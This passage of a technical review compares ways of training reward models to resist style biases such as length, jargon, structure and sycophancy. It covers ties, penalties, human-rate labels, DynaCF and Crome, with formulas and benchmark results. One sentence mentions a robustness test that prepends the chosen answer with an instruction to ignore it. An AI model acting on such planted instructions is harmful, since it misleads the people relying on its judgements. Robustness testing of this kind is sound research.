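Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, also trained a reward model to be more consistent. They used HelpSteer2, a data set in which people rated single answers, so they had a human score s for each answer instead of a winner for each pair. Llama-3-70B-instruct paraphrased every answer y into a new version y′. They then minimised

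(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term fits the human score. The second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase, and α, set to 10, controls the strength of this penalty. The penalty serves the same purpose as a tie label. For small margins m, it also has the same shape, because the tie loss is approximately 0.69 + m²/8.

Part of any improvement could come simply from having twice as many answers. As a comparison, Wu and colleagues trained another model with data augmentation, in which each paraphrase counts as a new example with the original's score:

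(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

Like the penalty, this baseline penalises the difference between the model's two scores, but with a weight of ½ instead of 10. If the scores are a and b and the human score is s, the augmentation loss equals 2((a + b)/2 − s)² + ½(a − b)². Suppose the human score is 3 and the model gives 4 to the answer and 2 to its paraphrase. The augmentation loss is 2, while the loss with the penalty is 41. The comparison therefore mostly shows the effect of giving consistency much more weight.

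Each cell below gives results for standard training, augmentation and the penalty, in that order. The last three columns show how many points of accuracy the model lost when Wu and colleagues transformed the test items.

| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after transformation | Lost overall | Lost to paraphrase | Lost to other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 93.0 / 90.5 | 78.3 / 80.8 / 82.6 | 15.3 / 12.2 / 7.9 | 5.0 / 3.1 / 1.4 | 15.9 / 12.7 / 8.3 |
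| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 67.5 / 66.4 | 54.1 / 54.6 / 57.7 | 16.6 / 12.9 / 8.7 | 6.6 / 6.8 / 6.4 | 17.1 / 13.3 / 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 79.8 / 78.9 | 75.3 / 72.6 / 73.1 | 9.2 / 7.2 / 5.8 | 11.8 / 2.4 / 3.9 | 9.1 / 7.4 / 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 85.2 / 84.9 | 65.9 / 67.0 / 69.1 | 20.7 / 18.2 / 15.8 | 4.9 / 4.9 / 5.5 | 21.9 / 19.3 / 16.6 |

On Chat Hard, the penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost when items were transformed, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of this apparent gain in robustness came from doing worse on the original items, where accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the transformed items rose by 3.6 points. In Safety, the entire apparent gain came from doing worse on the originals, because the penalised model was less accurate than the standard one both before and after transformation. Chat and Reasoning look better, because accuracy on transformed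 items rose by 4.3 and 3.2 points, more than it fell on the originals.

Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on transformed items is the better guide to quality, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. This is convincing for the benchmark's mathematics items, where the format of the final answer reveals the label, but less so for Chat Hard, where the label often depends on a small detail. For example, one item asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and the wrong answer names three. If paraphrases in the training data sometimes blurred such details, the penalty would have taught the model to overlook them, and the lower accuracy on the original items would reflect a real loss of quality.

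Most surprisingly, the training also helped with changes that the model had never seen. On Chat Hard, the accuracy loss from changes other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. These changes include typos, extra quotation marks and encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Another change, which starts the prompt with the chosen answer and an instruction to ignore it, is nothing like a paraphrase, yet the loss from it also shrank as α increased. The penalty may make the model depend less on exact wording in general, but the experiment doesn't establish the mechanism. Some of the smaller losses also reflect the lower starting accuracy.

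Oddly, the penalty barely reduced the accuracy lost to paraphrasing on Chat Hard, from 6.6 points to 6.4, and the loss on Reasoning rose slightly. The test used paraphrased prompts as well as paraphrased answers, whereas the training data contained only paraphrased answers. A paraphrased prompt may be harder to handle when the right choice depends on one word of it. Wu and colleagues tried paraphrasing prompts in training, but this worked less well in early experiments. Some of the test paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, in which case no training method could recover all of the lost accuracy.

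Training for consistency doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that score how well a robot carries out a written instruction. Training them to give the same score when the instruction is reworded improved both consistency and accuracy. Rewording the instruction leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, whereas rewording an answer changes what the model scores, so mistakes in the rewrite do more harm. The paper also reports that averaging scores over several wordings without retraining helped only partly and multiplied the number of model runs.

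### Ties labelled by people

All the ties so far come from methods assumed to make two answers equal. Asking people which pairs are equal avoids that assumption, but little text preference data records such judgments. The data for Meta's Llama 3 included near-ties that would have been useful here. Liu, Pan and colleagues point out that its annotators marked how much better the preferred answer was, on four levels, and that training discarded the two weakest.

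The clearest evidence comes from video. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired annotators to compare two generated videos for each prompt and let them declare a tie. The data set has 182,000 comparisons, each with separate verdicts on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave many of the tied pairs sizeable score margins. A model trained with ties gave them margins near zero and kept large margins for clear wins. Keeping those large margins matters because a model could also shrink the margins on ties by shrinking all its scores, which would leave style with as much relative influence as before.

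They didn't use the 50% label. They used an extension of Bradley–Terry that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967, which treats a tie as a third outcome. It adds a parameter θ, greater than 1, that sets how common ties are:

P(first wins) = σ(m − log θ)
P(second wins) = σ(−m − log θ)
P(tie) = 1 − P(first wins) − P(second wins)

With θ = 5, the value they chose, two videos with equal scores tie 67% of the time, and each wins 17% of the time. If the first video scores 2 points higher, it wins 60% of the time and ties 38% of the time.

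This changes the strength of the labels. At a margin of 2, a tie pushes the scores together with a force of 0.57, compared with 0.38 for the 50% label. A win pushes them apart with a force of 0.40, compared with 0.12 in the ordinary model. These stronger pushes would help produce the pattern in the video experiment. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes another version, Davidson's, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

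Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the error that results when people see ties in this way but have to choose anyway. If they choose at random, an ordinary model learns margins that are too small. With θ = 5, a true margin of 2 becomes 1.30. The 50% label doesn't correct this, because on average it has the same effect as a coin toss. But the answers keep their order, and a true margin of zero stays zero. The 50% label is therefore good enough for style-only pairs, where the target is zero, and the third outcome matters mainly if the developer cares about the size of the other margins.

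Liu, Ge and Zhu also tested the method on text, but they used language models to label the ties because human-labelled ones were scarce. To show how common near-ties are, they searched a well-known human data set for pairs whose average margin across ten reward models was close to zero. In one pair, a user asks for help planning an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user wants to do, and the other begins with "Sure" and asks what kind of program the user wants. A tie seems right, and training on it would discourage a bonus for "Sure".

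Ties labelled by annotators are less controlled than constructed ones, since the two answers also differ in content. An annotator may call a tie because the advantages of each answer cancel out, or because they don't know which is better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which proposes a method for graded labels, uses a single category for answers that seem about equal and for cases where the annotator is unsure. An unsure annotator may have missed a factual error that a reward model ought to penalise.

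### When a tie is the wrong label

The most obvious failure is a rewrite that changes the content. Suppose that in many pairs, one answer omits the reason ice floats. In four-fifths of these pairs, the complete answer is labelled the winner. In the rest, the rewriter dropped the reason by mistake and the pair is labelled a tie. The average label for the complete answer is then 90%, which limits the best margin to 2.2 however much data is used. Reversed labels in place of the ties would do more damage, lowering the limit to 1.39, but the ties still teach the model that the omission matters less than it does. Developers therefore need to check the content before they assign the label.

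A tie is also wrong if people prefer one of the styles, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found for structure and jargon. The general loss allows a more accurate label. If 30% of readers prefer the version with jargon, a label of 0.3 leads to a margin of −0.85, whereas a tie leads to zero. The developer needs human judgements to set such a label.

Some prompts ask for a particular format, such as Crome's global warming example, which asks for a table. Srivastava and colleagues have a language model list and weight the qualities that matter for this prompt, and it gives format 15% and conciseness 10%. Turning the table into a paragraph would preserve every fact but make the answer worse, so labelling the two versions as equal would train the reward model to disregard the request. Labelling a short and a long version as equal would likewise conflict with any Crome pair in which the more concise answer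 is preferred.

Even a change that preserves the meaning can make an answer worse. For example, wrapping an answer in quotation marks arguably justifies a lower score, as Wu and colleagues point out. Their benchmark therefore mainly tests rankings, by applying the same change to both answers and checking whether the better one still scores higher.

Labelling two bad answers as equal can also be a mistake. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for video, considers pairs in which annotators had separately marked both videos as defective, for example because of deformed bodies. One deformity may be much worse than the other, so the videos may not be equally bad. Adding 150,000 such pairs reduced the reward model's accuracy, and a video generator trained with that model produced less realistic people. Likewise, two written explanations of why ice floats shouldn't count as equal just because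 both are wrong.

A developer who doubts that two styles are equally good could train on pairs built like those in Wu and colleagues' test, rewriting both answers in the same new style and keeping the human label. This requires only that the better answer stays better in the new style. But if the model adds a fixed bonus for bullet points, these pairs can't remove it, because the bonus is the same in both scores and cancels out. Removing it requires pairs whose answers differ in style, and the developer then has to decide how much the style difference should count.

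## Training on restyled answers labelled as worse

A tie label trains a reward model to ignore a feature. If the model strongly favours a feature people dislike, such as jargon, a developer may want to train it to penalise that feature instead. The usual method is to add the feature to the losing answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the biases of their four reward models and then retrained them this way.

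### Building the pairs

The new pairs came from the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, which the models had already seen in training. For structure, jargon and vagueness, GPT-4o identified pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then added it to the rejected answer. The original chosen answer was still labelled as better. The rule for selecting pairs must have been different for length, because the longer answer in any pair counted as having the feature.

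They made 1,000 such pairs each for length and vagueness, 750 each for structure and jargon, and 500 for sycophancy. To keep the training data from drifting too far from normal conversations, they added 250 ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs to each of the structure and jargon sets, but none to the other three. They trained each model on its set for three epochs.

In the ice example, the plain answer is chosen and the wrong answer ("water shrinks by about 9%") is rejected. The plain answer is still chosen after jargon is added to the wrong answer, for example "Ice exhibits a lower density than the liquid phase owing to a volumetric contraction of roughly 9% upon crystallisation."

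### What the difference in content does

The two answers in this pair disagree about what water does when it freezes, so they differ in more than style. A model can predict the label correctly by penalising jargon or by detecting the error.

Suppose a reward model adds a content score and a style score. The plain answer scores 2 points higher on content, and the jargon version scores 1 point higher on style. The margin is then 1 in favour of the plain answer, and training on the pair pushes the margin up with a force of 0.27. If the two answers had the same content and the jargon version were labelled worse, the margin would be −1 and the force 0.73. The difference in content therefore removes almost two-thirds of the correction, and some of the remaining correction goes into the content score.

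In return, the label is more likely to be correct. An annotator has already preferred the chosen answer, so the label is right as long as jargon doesn't make up for the rejected answer's faults, which can be true even if readers slightly like jargon. If the pair were two versions of the same answer, labelling the one with jargon as worse would be right only if readers disliked jargon.

The label can still be wrong if the rewrite improves the rejected answer too much, so He and colleagues checked their pairs with a second GPT-4o call. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, which introduced JudgeBiasBench, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 500 human-labelled pairs for each style feature. They added the feature to the rejected answer, removed it from the chosen one, and kept the pair only if a stronger language model's verdict on the rewritten answers matched the human label. That left 397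 pairs for emotional tone but only 291 for length. The judge would probably have disagreed with some of the discarded labels even before the rewrite, but the low count for length suggests that lengthening a bad answer and shortening a good one often changes which is better.

### What retraining changed

Average miscalibration, the share of test pairs where the model disagreed with most raters, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and RewardBench scores barely changed.

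| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Miscalibration fell most for vagueness, but making an answer vague removes substance, so "worse" is the correct label there. Across the other four features, miscalibration fell by only about 3 points on average. That drop came entirely from jargon, and miscalibration rose on average across the remaining three.

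The jargon result is also less impressive than it looks. After retraining, the models chose the jargon-heavy answer 21.7% of the time, close to people's 20.9%. But miscalibration had started above 50%, so a fall of 17 points left it above 33%. Two judges who chose independently at those rates would disagree on 33.5% of pairs, so there is little sign that the models had learned on which pairs people prefer jargon. A model that never chose jargon would have disagreed with people on only 20.9% of pairs.

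Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. The models' preference for structure had been about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy slightly weaker, so reducing either moved the models away from people's preferences. The intervals for both increases include zero, so the increases could be due to chance. The intervals are probably too wide, though, because they were calculated as if the scores before and after retraining came from separate samples, when both came from the same test pairs.

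A model trained on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness did nearly as well as the separate models. Its length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, about the same as with 1,000 length pairs alone, and its jargon skew fell to just over 23%. RewardBench accuracy dropped by about 0.9%.

The experiment has no control trained on ordinary pairs. In the RewardExplainer experiments, such a control achieved more than half of the improvement on one of the main tests. GPT-4o also used the same instructions to add features to both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the retrained models may be better at resisting GPT-4o's version of jargon than jargon in general.

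### Why a penalty overshoots

When the two scores are equal, a pair labelled as a tie gives zero gradient with respect to the score difference, while a preference pair still gives a gradient of magnitude 0.5. The preference pair's gradient never quite reaches zero.

The table compares the labels for two answers with the same content, one plain and one with jargon. The margin is the jargon answer's score minus the plain one's. Training lowers the jargon answer's relative score where the number is positive and raises it where the number is negative. In the last column, the label is the share of matched pairs in which people preferred jargon.

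| Margin | Jargon labelled worse | Tie | Human rate (20.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| −1.33 | 0.21 | −0.29 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.16 |

Only the first label keeps pushing the two scores apart however large the margin between them. A difference in content weakens this push but doesn't stop or reverse it. If the plain answer is already 2 points ahead on content and the model is neutral about jargon, the pair still pushes with a force of 0.12, and part of that force trains the model to penalise jargon.

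Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a more general account. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs with the same kind of loss but no separate reward model. Early in training, all the margins are close to zero, so every pair counts about equally in the update. The weight on a style feature therefore rises if winners have more of that feature than losers on average, and falls if they have less. In their linear model, an average difference usually leaves a lasting preference, which more data of the same kind doesn't remove. They recommend choosing the winner of each equal pair at random, because "single-direction labeling injects bias".

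In the constructed pairs for structure, the answer with a list is always labelled as worse. The 250 Arena pairs were too few to balance this. Even if each had a list in just one answer, and the list won 65.5% of the time as in the Skywork data, lists would win only 164 of the 1,000 training pairs. A model that scored answers on layout alone would fit these pairs best by scoring lists 1.63 lower than answers without them. The retrained models still scored the more structured answer higher in about 79.5% of test pairs, probably because they started with a strong preference for structure and training was short. Longer training would probably have lowered that figure.

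### Labelling at the human rate

A developer can also use z, the share of people who prefer the restyled answer, as the label. The push then stops where σ(m) equals z, at

m = ln(z / (1 − z))

If people choose the structured answer 65.5% of the time, the margin settles at ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64. The model then still adds a modest bonus for structure, which a plain answer can overcome if its content scores more than 0.64 higher.

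However, the rate has to come from answers with the same content. The 65.5% comes from ordinary Skywork pairs, where the structured answer may also have been better in other ways, so it is only an illustration here. For jargon, using ordinary pairs would reverse the sign of the margin. The 54.4% from ordinary pairs gives a margin of +0.18, while the 20.9% from matched pairs gives −1.33.

Even a margin of −1.33 is probably too strong, because 20.9% is the share of majority verdicts among three raters, and majority voting exaggerates the more common preference. If every question were alike and each rater had a 29% chance of preferring jargon, jargon would win the majority vote about 21% of the time. The label should then be 0.29, and the margin would settle at about −0.87. Developers should therefore calculate the label from the individual votes.

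Using a single rate for all questions also makes success harder to measure. A model that learned a margin of −0.87 for every jargon pair would predict people's votes correctly on average, but it would always score the plain answer higher. Skew counts only which answer scores higher, so the model's skew would be 0%, which looks like overcorrection. To match people's skew as well, the model's margins must vary by question, which requires enough votes to tell where jargon helps.

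Soft labels can be hard to use well. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among annotators as a soft label in Bradley–Terry training. The resulting model was 0.4 points less accurate on RewardBench than one trained on ordinary labels, a difference well within chance variation. The training data were ordinary preference pairs, so the result is only weak evidence about restyled ones.

Zhang and colleagues' point that a policy will exploit even a real human preference is also a reason to aim below the human rate.

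### Restyled answers as probes

*DynaCF* uses restyled answers to find pairs that teach the model to rely on style, without giving the restyled answers labels of their own. It makes plainer versions of the chosen answer, checks how much the margin over the rejected answer changes, and gives the original pair less weight in training if the change is large.

Let m be the margin for the original pair and m′ₖ the margin when the k-th restyled version replaces the chosen answer. With K versions, the sensitivity s and the weight w are

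s = (1/K) Σ |m − m′ₖ| + μ · (share of versions with m′ₖ < 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − γs)

The second term in s, scaled by μ, adds a penalty when the rejected answer scores higher than the restyled one. γ is 1 in the experiments. If removing the bullet points lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.8, s is 0.4 and the pair's weight w is 0.6. If the margin falls to 0.2, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. The training loss for the pair is w times the usual −log σ(m).

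Fixed rules restyle the answers, so no language model adds its own style to the text. The rules strip Markdown, cut repetition, replace confident or flattering phrases, and shorten the chosen answer if it is much longer than the rejected one. The edited version must keep at least 55% of the original words, or 85% for mathematics and 75% for code. Mathematics and code must also keep every number. A pair with no valid restyled version has full weight.

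The simple case in which the longer answer wins 80% of the time helps explain how this works. Take a model that knows only which answer is longer and prefers it by a margin of b. Shortening a long winner to match the loser reduces the margin to zero, so the pair's weight is 1 − b. Pairs where the shorter answer won have nothing to shorten and keep full weight. The two groups balance when

0.8 · (1 − b) · (1 − σ(b)) = 0.2 · σ(b)

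which gives b ≈ 0.56, compared with 1.39 in ordinary training. The model still expects the longer answer to win 64% of the time. As its preference for length weakens, restyling changes the margin less and the weights go back up. This keeps the method from turning a preference for length into a penalty, but it also keeps the preference from disappearing.

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model, on a set of human preferences and tested it on RM-Bench.

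| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Fixed before training | 88.7 | 72.1 | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| Fixed after a short warm-up | 90.0 | 73.2 | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Updated throughout training | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |

Hard accuracy, measured on pairs where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. This is a large gain, but 50% is chance, so the model had stopped favouring the wrong answer without learning to choose the better one. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Scoring the extra answers made training about 12% more expensive.

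Fixing the weights before training produced a worse model than using no weights. Before training, the model hasn't learned any preferences, so changes in its scores are a poor guide to which pairs will later lead it to favour style. Fixed weights also can't account for preferences that develop during training. Updating the weights at intervals gave Hard accuracies between 44.1% and 48.4%, and shorter intervals worked better.

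The formula ignores the direction of the change, so it can reduce the weight of pairs that could have corrected the model. For example, if a model unfairly penalises length, shortening a long winner raises the margin and the pair loses weight. The second term also lowers the weight of pairs the model already gets wrong, even if restyling makes no difference. And because the formula uses absolute differences in score, more pairs get the minimum weight when a model's scores are larger overall.

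### Choosing between them

No published experiment appears to compare ties, penalties, human-rate labels and probes on the same restyled pairs. Two experiments come close.

The first is in *DynaCF*, which trained on the restyled pairs as well as using them as probes. The restyled chosen answer was still labelled the winner, so these pairs removed style from the winner instead of adding it to the loser. Overall RM-Bench accuracy fell from 73.1% to 72.6% with a small weight on the extra pairs and to 71.8% with a larger one. This slightly favours using the pairs only as probes, but it doesn't test penalties like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

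The second, in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trained translation and summarisation policies on pairs whose two answers were about equally good. Adding these pairs lowered performance under ordinary DPO, but not when they were labelled as ties and the loss allowed for ties. This supports using ties when neither answer is better, though the answers in each pair weren't restyled versions of each other.

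| Method | Where the margin between two styles settles | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Zero | The rewrite keeps the content and people don't care about the feature |
| Restyled answer loses | No fixed point | People clearly dislike the feature and the model strongly favours it |
| Human rate | ln(z / (1 − z)) | People have a moderate preference and enough of them have voted |
| Probe | Depends on the original data | The developer trusts the original labels more than any label for the rewrite |

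Ties are the best default for a feature that shouldn't matter. Moya and colleagues tested them on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while details such as lobby size were only correlated with it in the training data. When the researchers reversed that correlation, accuracy was 64.2% after ordinary training and 86.7% after training with ties. Accuracy on data with the original correlation stayed at about 92%.

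Ties can be more effective when those with the largest margins are selected, much as Crome's filter does. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested this on a similar hotel task in *Selective Tie Learning*. With 500 ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1% when they chose the largest margins and 74.6% when they chose at random.

By these criteria, jargon is a reasonable candidate for a penalty, but structure isn't. A human-rate label seems more suitable for length, provided the extra words are only padding, because people prefer the shorter answer about two-thirds of the time but individual raters often disagree. Probes are useful when a developer can remove a feature by rule but has no human judgements of the result.

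A developer who does use penalties needs to decide when to stop training, because the loss doesn't determine this. One way is to set aside matched pairs with human votes, measure the model's skew on them during training, and stop when it matches the skew in the votes. This check would have ruled out the structure run before it started, since the models already chose the structured answer about as often as people did.

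## Training on answers made worse in content

Ties and penalties control how much style affects the score, but they don't train a reward model to recognize a good answer. A model that gives every answer the same score fits every tie perfectly, even though its scores don't distinguish true answers from false ones. Ordinary preference pairs contain information about quality, but the better answer often differs in style too. Content-degrading pairs are meant to separate quality from style by pairing an answer with a damaged version that should be similar in style.

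These pairs act on a style preference only indirectly. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for getting the fact about ice right and 2 points for bullet points. It then scores a wrong answer with bullet points 1 point higher than a correct plain one. Training on pairs of plain answers, one right and one wrong, doesn't change the bonus for bullet points, but it can raise the reward for being right from 1 point to 4. The correct plain answer then scores 2 points higher than the wrong one with bullet points. If two answers are equally correct, though, the one with bullet points still scores higher, so a developer also needs to train on ties.

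This may explain why Crome did slightly better on reWordBench without any ties than with its default ones.

### How Crome builds its pairs

Srivastava and colleagues start with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. A language model they call the oracle, usually Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, does most of the work:

1. The oracle reads a prompt with its two answers and names five attributes that matter for judging answers to that prompt. It gives them weights that add up to 1.
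2. For each attribute, it lists five concrete things that would raise or lower it, such as leaving out a key step.
3. It rewrites the chosen answer five times, making it clearly worse on one attribute each time. It also rewrites the rejected answer five times, making it better on one attribute each time. Its instructions are to leave everything else as it was.
4. A further prompt asks whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
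5. The original answer wins against its degraded versions, and the upgraded versions win against their original.

These labels require less judgment than ordinary preference labels. They depend only on whether an edit made an answer better or worse, as intended, and not on which of two different answers is better overall, so an upgraded answer can still be poor.

Crome then applies the same filter as RRM, which drops pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly with confidence. Crome generates about 20 new pairs, including ties, for each original pair, and about 2.5 of them remain after checking and filtering.

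The filter saves training time but increases the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rewrites accidentally improve the answer they were supposed to damage. Suppose also that the first model scores the better answer clearly higher in 80% of pairs and scores the two answers about equally in the rest. The filter then keeps 19 of the 95 correctly labelled pairs and all 5 mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 21%.

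### One answer, five ways to make it worse

In Srivastava and colleagues' example about global warming, the prompt asks for a table. The chosen answer has two rows, a short introduction and a closing caution.

| Attribute | What the rewriter did | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | 135 |
| Accuracy | Replaced the mechanisms with false ones, so that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" | 123 |
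| Completeness | Emptied the cells that described the causes | 55 |
| Clarity | Cut the explanations of how each cause leads to warming | 100 |
| Format | Turned the table into a paragraph | 132 |
| Conciseness | Added repetition and chatty remarks | 219 |

The accuracy edit comes closest to the ideal because it keeps the layout the same and barely changes the length. The format and conciseness edits change what most people would call style, but Crome sensibly counts both as quality here because of what the prompt asks for. The padded version also trains the model directly against padding.

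Four of the five degraded answers in this example are shorter than the original. Improving the accuracy of the rejected answer lengthened it from about 64 words to 96, and improving its completeness lengthened it to 107. A reward model could therefore get the example's accuracy and completeness pairs right by choosing the longer answer. This is only one example, so the average may differ, and Crome scored 83.1% on RewardBench items with a shorter correct answer, which suggests that it didn't learn a strong preference for length.

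### RewardBench results

On RewardBench, pairwise models built on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.22% with ordinary training, 82.54% with RRM and 87.84% with Crome. These are averages over three training runs, and the scores for RRM and Crome varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. The table gives results for ordinary training, RRM and Crome, in that order, in all six settings that Srivastava and colleagues tested.

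| Reward model | Average | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, pairwise | 81.2 / 82.5 / 87.8 | 63.6 / 71.1 / 72.3 | 77.5 / 74.7 / 87.1 |
| Gemma 9B, pointwise | 79.1 / 83.5 / 85.5 | 58.9 / 69.2 / 65.8 | 69.3 / 73.1 / 84.1 |
| Qwen 7B, pairwise | 78.2 / 82.0 / 83.2 | 52.9 / 64.8 / 61.7 | 74.0 / 75.3 / 82.2 |
| Qwen 7B, pointwise | 72.7 / 78.2 / 80.8 | 46.3 / 59.7 / 58.7 | 68.0 / 72.4 / 78.9 |
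| Gemma 2B, pairwise | 53.8 / 66.2 / 70.7 | 33.3 / 43.8 / 50.0 | 42.0 / 47.6 / 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B, pointwise | 65.5 / 67.0 / 72.5 | 38.3 / 49.3 / 53.6 | 50.2 / 50.1 / 60.0 |

Crome has the best average in all six settings, but RRM scores higher on Chat Hard in three of them. RRM's training is closer to that part of the test, since it includes pairs in which the rejected answer was written for another prompt. Crome pairs answers with unrelated prompts only as ties.

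One RewardBench item shows the kind of detail that Crome can detect. The prompt asks for a list of fruit to be put in alphabetical order, and the list includes apples and oranges twice each. Crome ranked the answer that kept the duplicates higher, while the ordinary model and RRM favored the one that dropped them.

In the first row, Crome scores 12.4 points higher than RRM on Safety, which accounts for 3.1 points of its 5.3-point lead in the overall average. But much of the Safety gain seems to reflect gaps in UltraFeedback. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs from the Skywork collection instead, the ordinary model scored 88.7% on Safety, higher than Crome had with UltraFeedback. RRM scored 90.1% and Crome 91.4%. Crome's lead in the overall average shrank to 1.8 points.

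Crome may also treat safety prompts separately. Its published instruction for degrading answers is labeled "Non-Safety", and the appendix has no safety version. Safety scores can also rise without new content in the training data. *DynaCF*, which only reweights existing pairs, gained 8.2 points on the safety part of RM-Bench with a 4-billion-parameter model, but only 1.1 with a stronger 8-billion-parameter model.

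More ordinary training data doesn't explain Crome's lead. Giving RRM 50% more examples left its average at 82.6%, while Crome still reached about 86% with two-thirds of its usual training set. The rewrites cost about $120 for 600,000 answers, compared with about $300 for training the reward model.

### How much comes from the oracle

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a weaker oracle, Gemma-3-27B. Crome's average on RewardBench fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, still 2.6 points above RRM. On reWordBench it fell from 73.1% to 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for RRM. About half of Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench, and over half on reWordBench, therefore depended on the better oracle. On Chat Hard, Crome with the weaker oracle scored 68.8%, below RRM's 72.0%.

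Srivastava and colleagues also tested the oracles as judges on RewardBench. Gemini scored 85.0% and Gemma 83.0%, each lower than the reward model trained on its rewrites. They conclude that Crome does more than copy the oracle's preferences. That seems right, because damaging an answer on purpose is easier than finding an error in someone else's. The writer of the damaged version already knows where the damage is, so the label can be more accurate than the oracle's verdict on the same two answers would have been. The knowledge still comes from the oracle, though, and the 85.0% may understate Gemini's ability as a judge, since it had no list of attributes to work from.

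The choice of attributes also matters. RewardBench accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers replaced the oracle's lists with five fixed style features, including emojis and the active or passive voice. The exact list matters less, and the two oracles agreed on about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes for 50 prompts.

### Equal length, different content

Kim and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) used content-degrading pairs to counter a single artifact, length. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini edit the answers in two ways.

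Content-fixed edits change the length but are supposed to keep the meaning. They add or remove filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences, or they paraphrase and switch between prose and bullet points. Length-fixed edits are supposed to change the content but keep the answer in the same length bin. They remove details, substitute facts, add examples, or swap figurative for literal wording. A classifier discarded edits that seemed to have changed the wrong thing, which left about 472,000 content-fixed and 466,000 length-fixed pairs.

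The content-fixed edits test whether a reference reward model chose the longer answer because of its length. Kim and colleagues match the two lengths by cutting the long answer or stretching the short one, and they classify a pair as length-biased if more than half of these versions reverse the model's choice. They classified 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) as length-biased. For most pairs, the choice either never reversed or reversed almost every time.

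The 47.43% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a paraphrase of the same length would flip the choice. Kim and colleagues also identify the reference model only as OpenLLaMA-3B, the name of a base model that predicts text, and describe no preference training for it. If it had none, its scores would be more or less arbitrary, and so would the figure.

In a flipped pair, the answer that the reference model now scores higher is labeled the winner, although no person has judged the two answers. Kim and colleagues collected 198,778 flipped pairs and added 213,699 length-fixed pairs, in which the original answer is labeled the winner over its edited version. After removing duplicates, they had 412,286 triplets of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

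Some of the length-fixed labels look wrong. In one example, an answer about the singer Billy Joel mentions his albums *The Stranger* and *River of Dreams*. The "elaboration" edit adds a hit single from each, both correctly attributed. This makes the answer more informative, but it is labeled as worse in the training data.

A more basic problem is that all 412,286 pairs, of both kinds, match the two answers in length. A fixed bonus for length therefore cancels out, as the bonus for bullet points does in the ice example. Training can weaken the length bonus only indirectly, by strengthening other preferences or overwriting what the model learned before.

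### Less length bias, but little sign of better judgement

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model on these triplets. They tested length bias directly on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred an answer at least two length bins shorter than the other. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, shorter answer better | 50 | 24.9 | 49.3 |
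| RewardBench, Chat | 50 | 71.8 | 49.1 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 50 | 48.5 | 51.0 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 50 | 33.4 | 52.9 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 50 | 42.0 | 49.5 |
| RewardBench, average | 50 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| RewardBench 2, average without Ties | 25 | 25.0 | 27.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 25 | 36.4 | 46.1 |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 25 | 35.0 | 24.4 |

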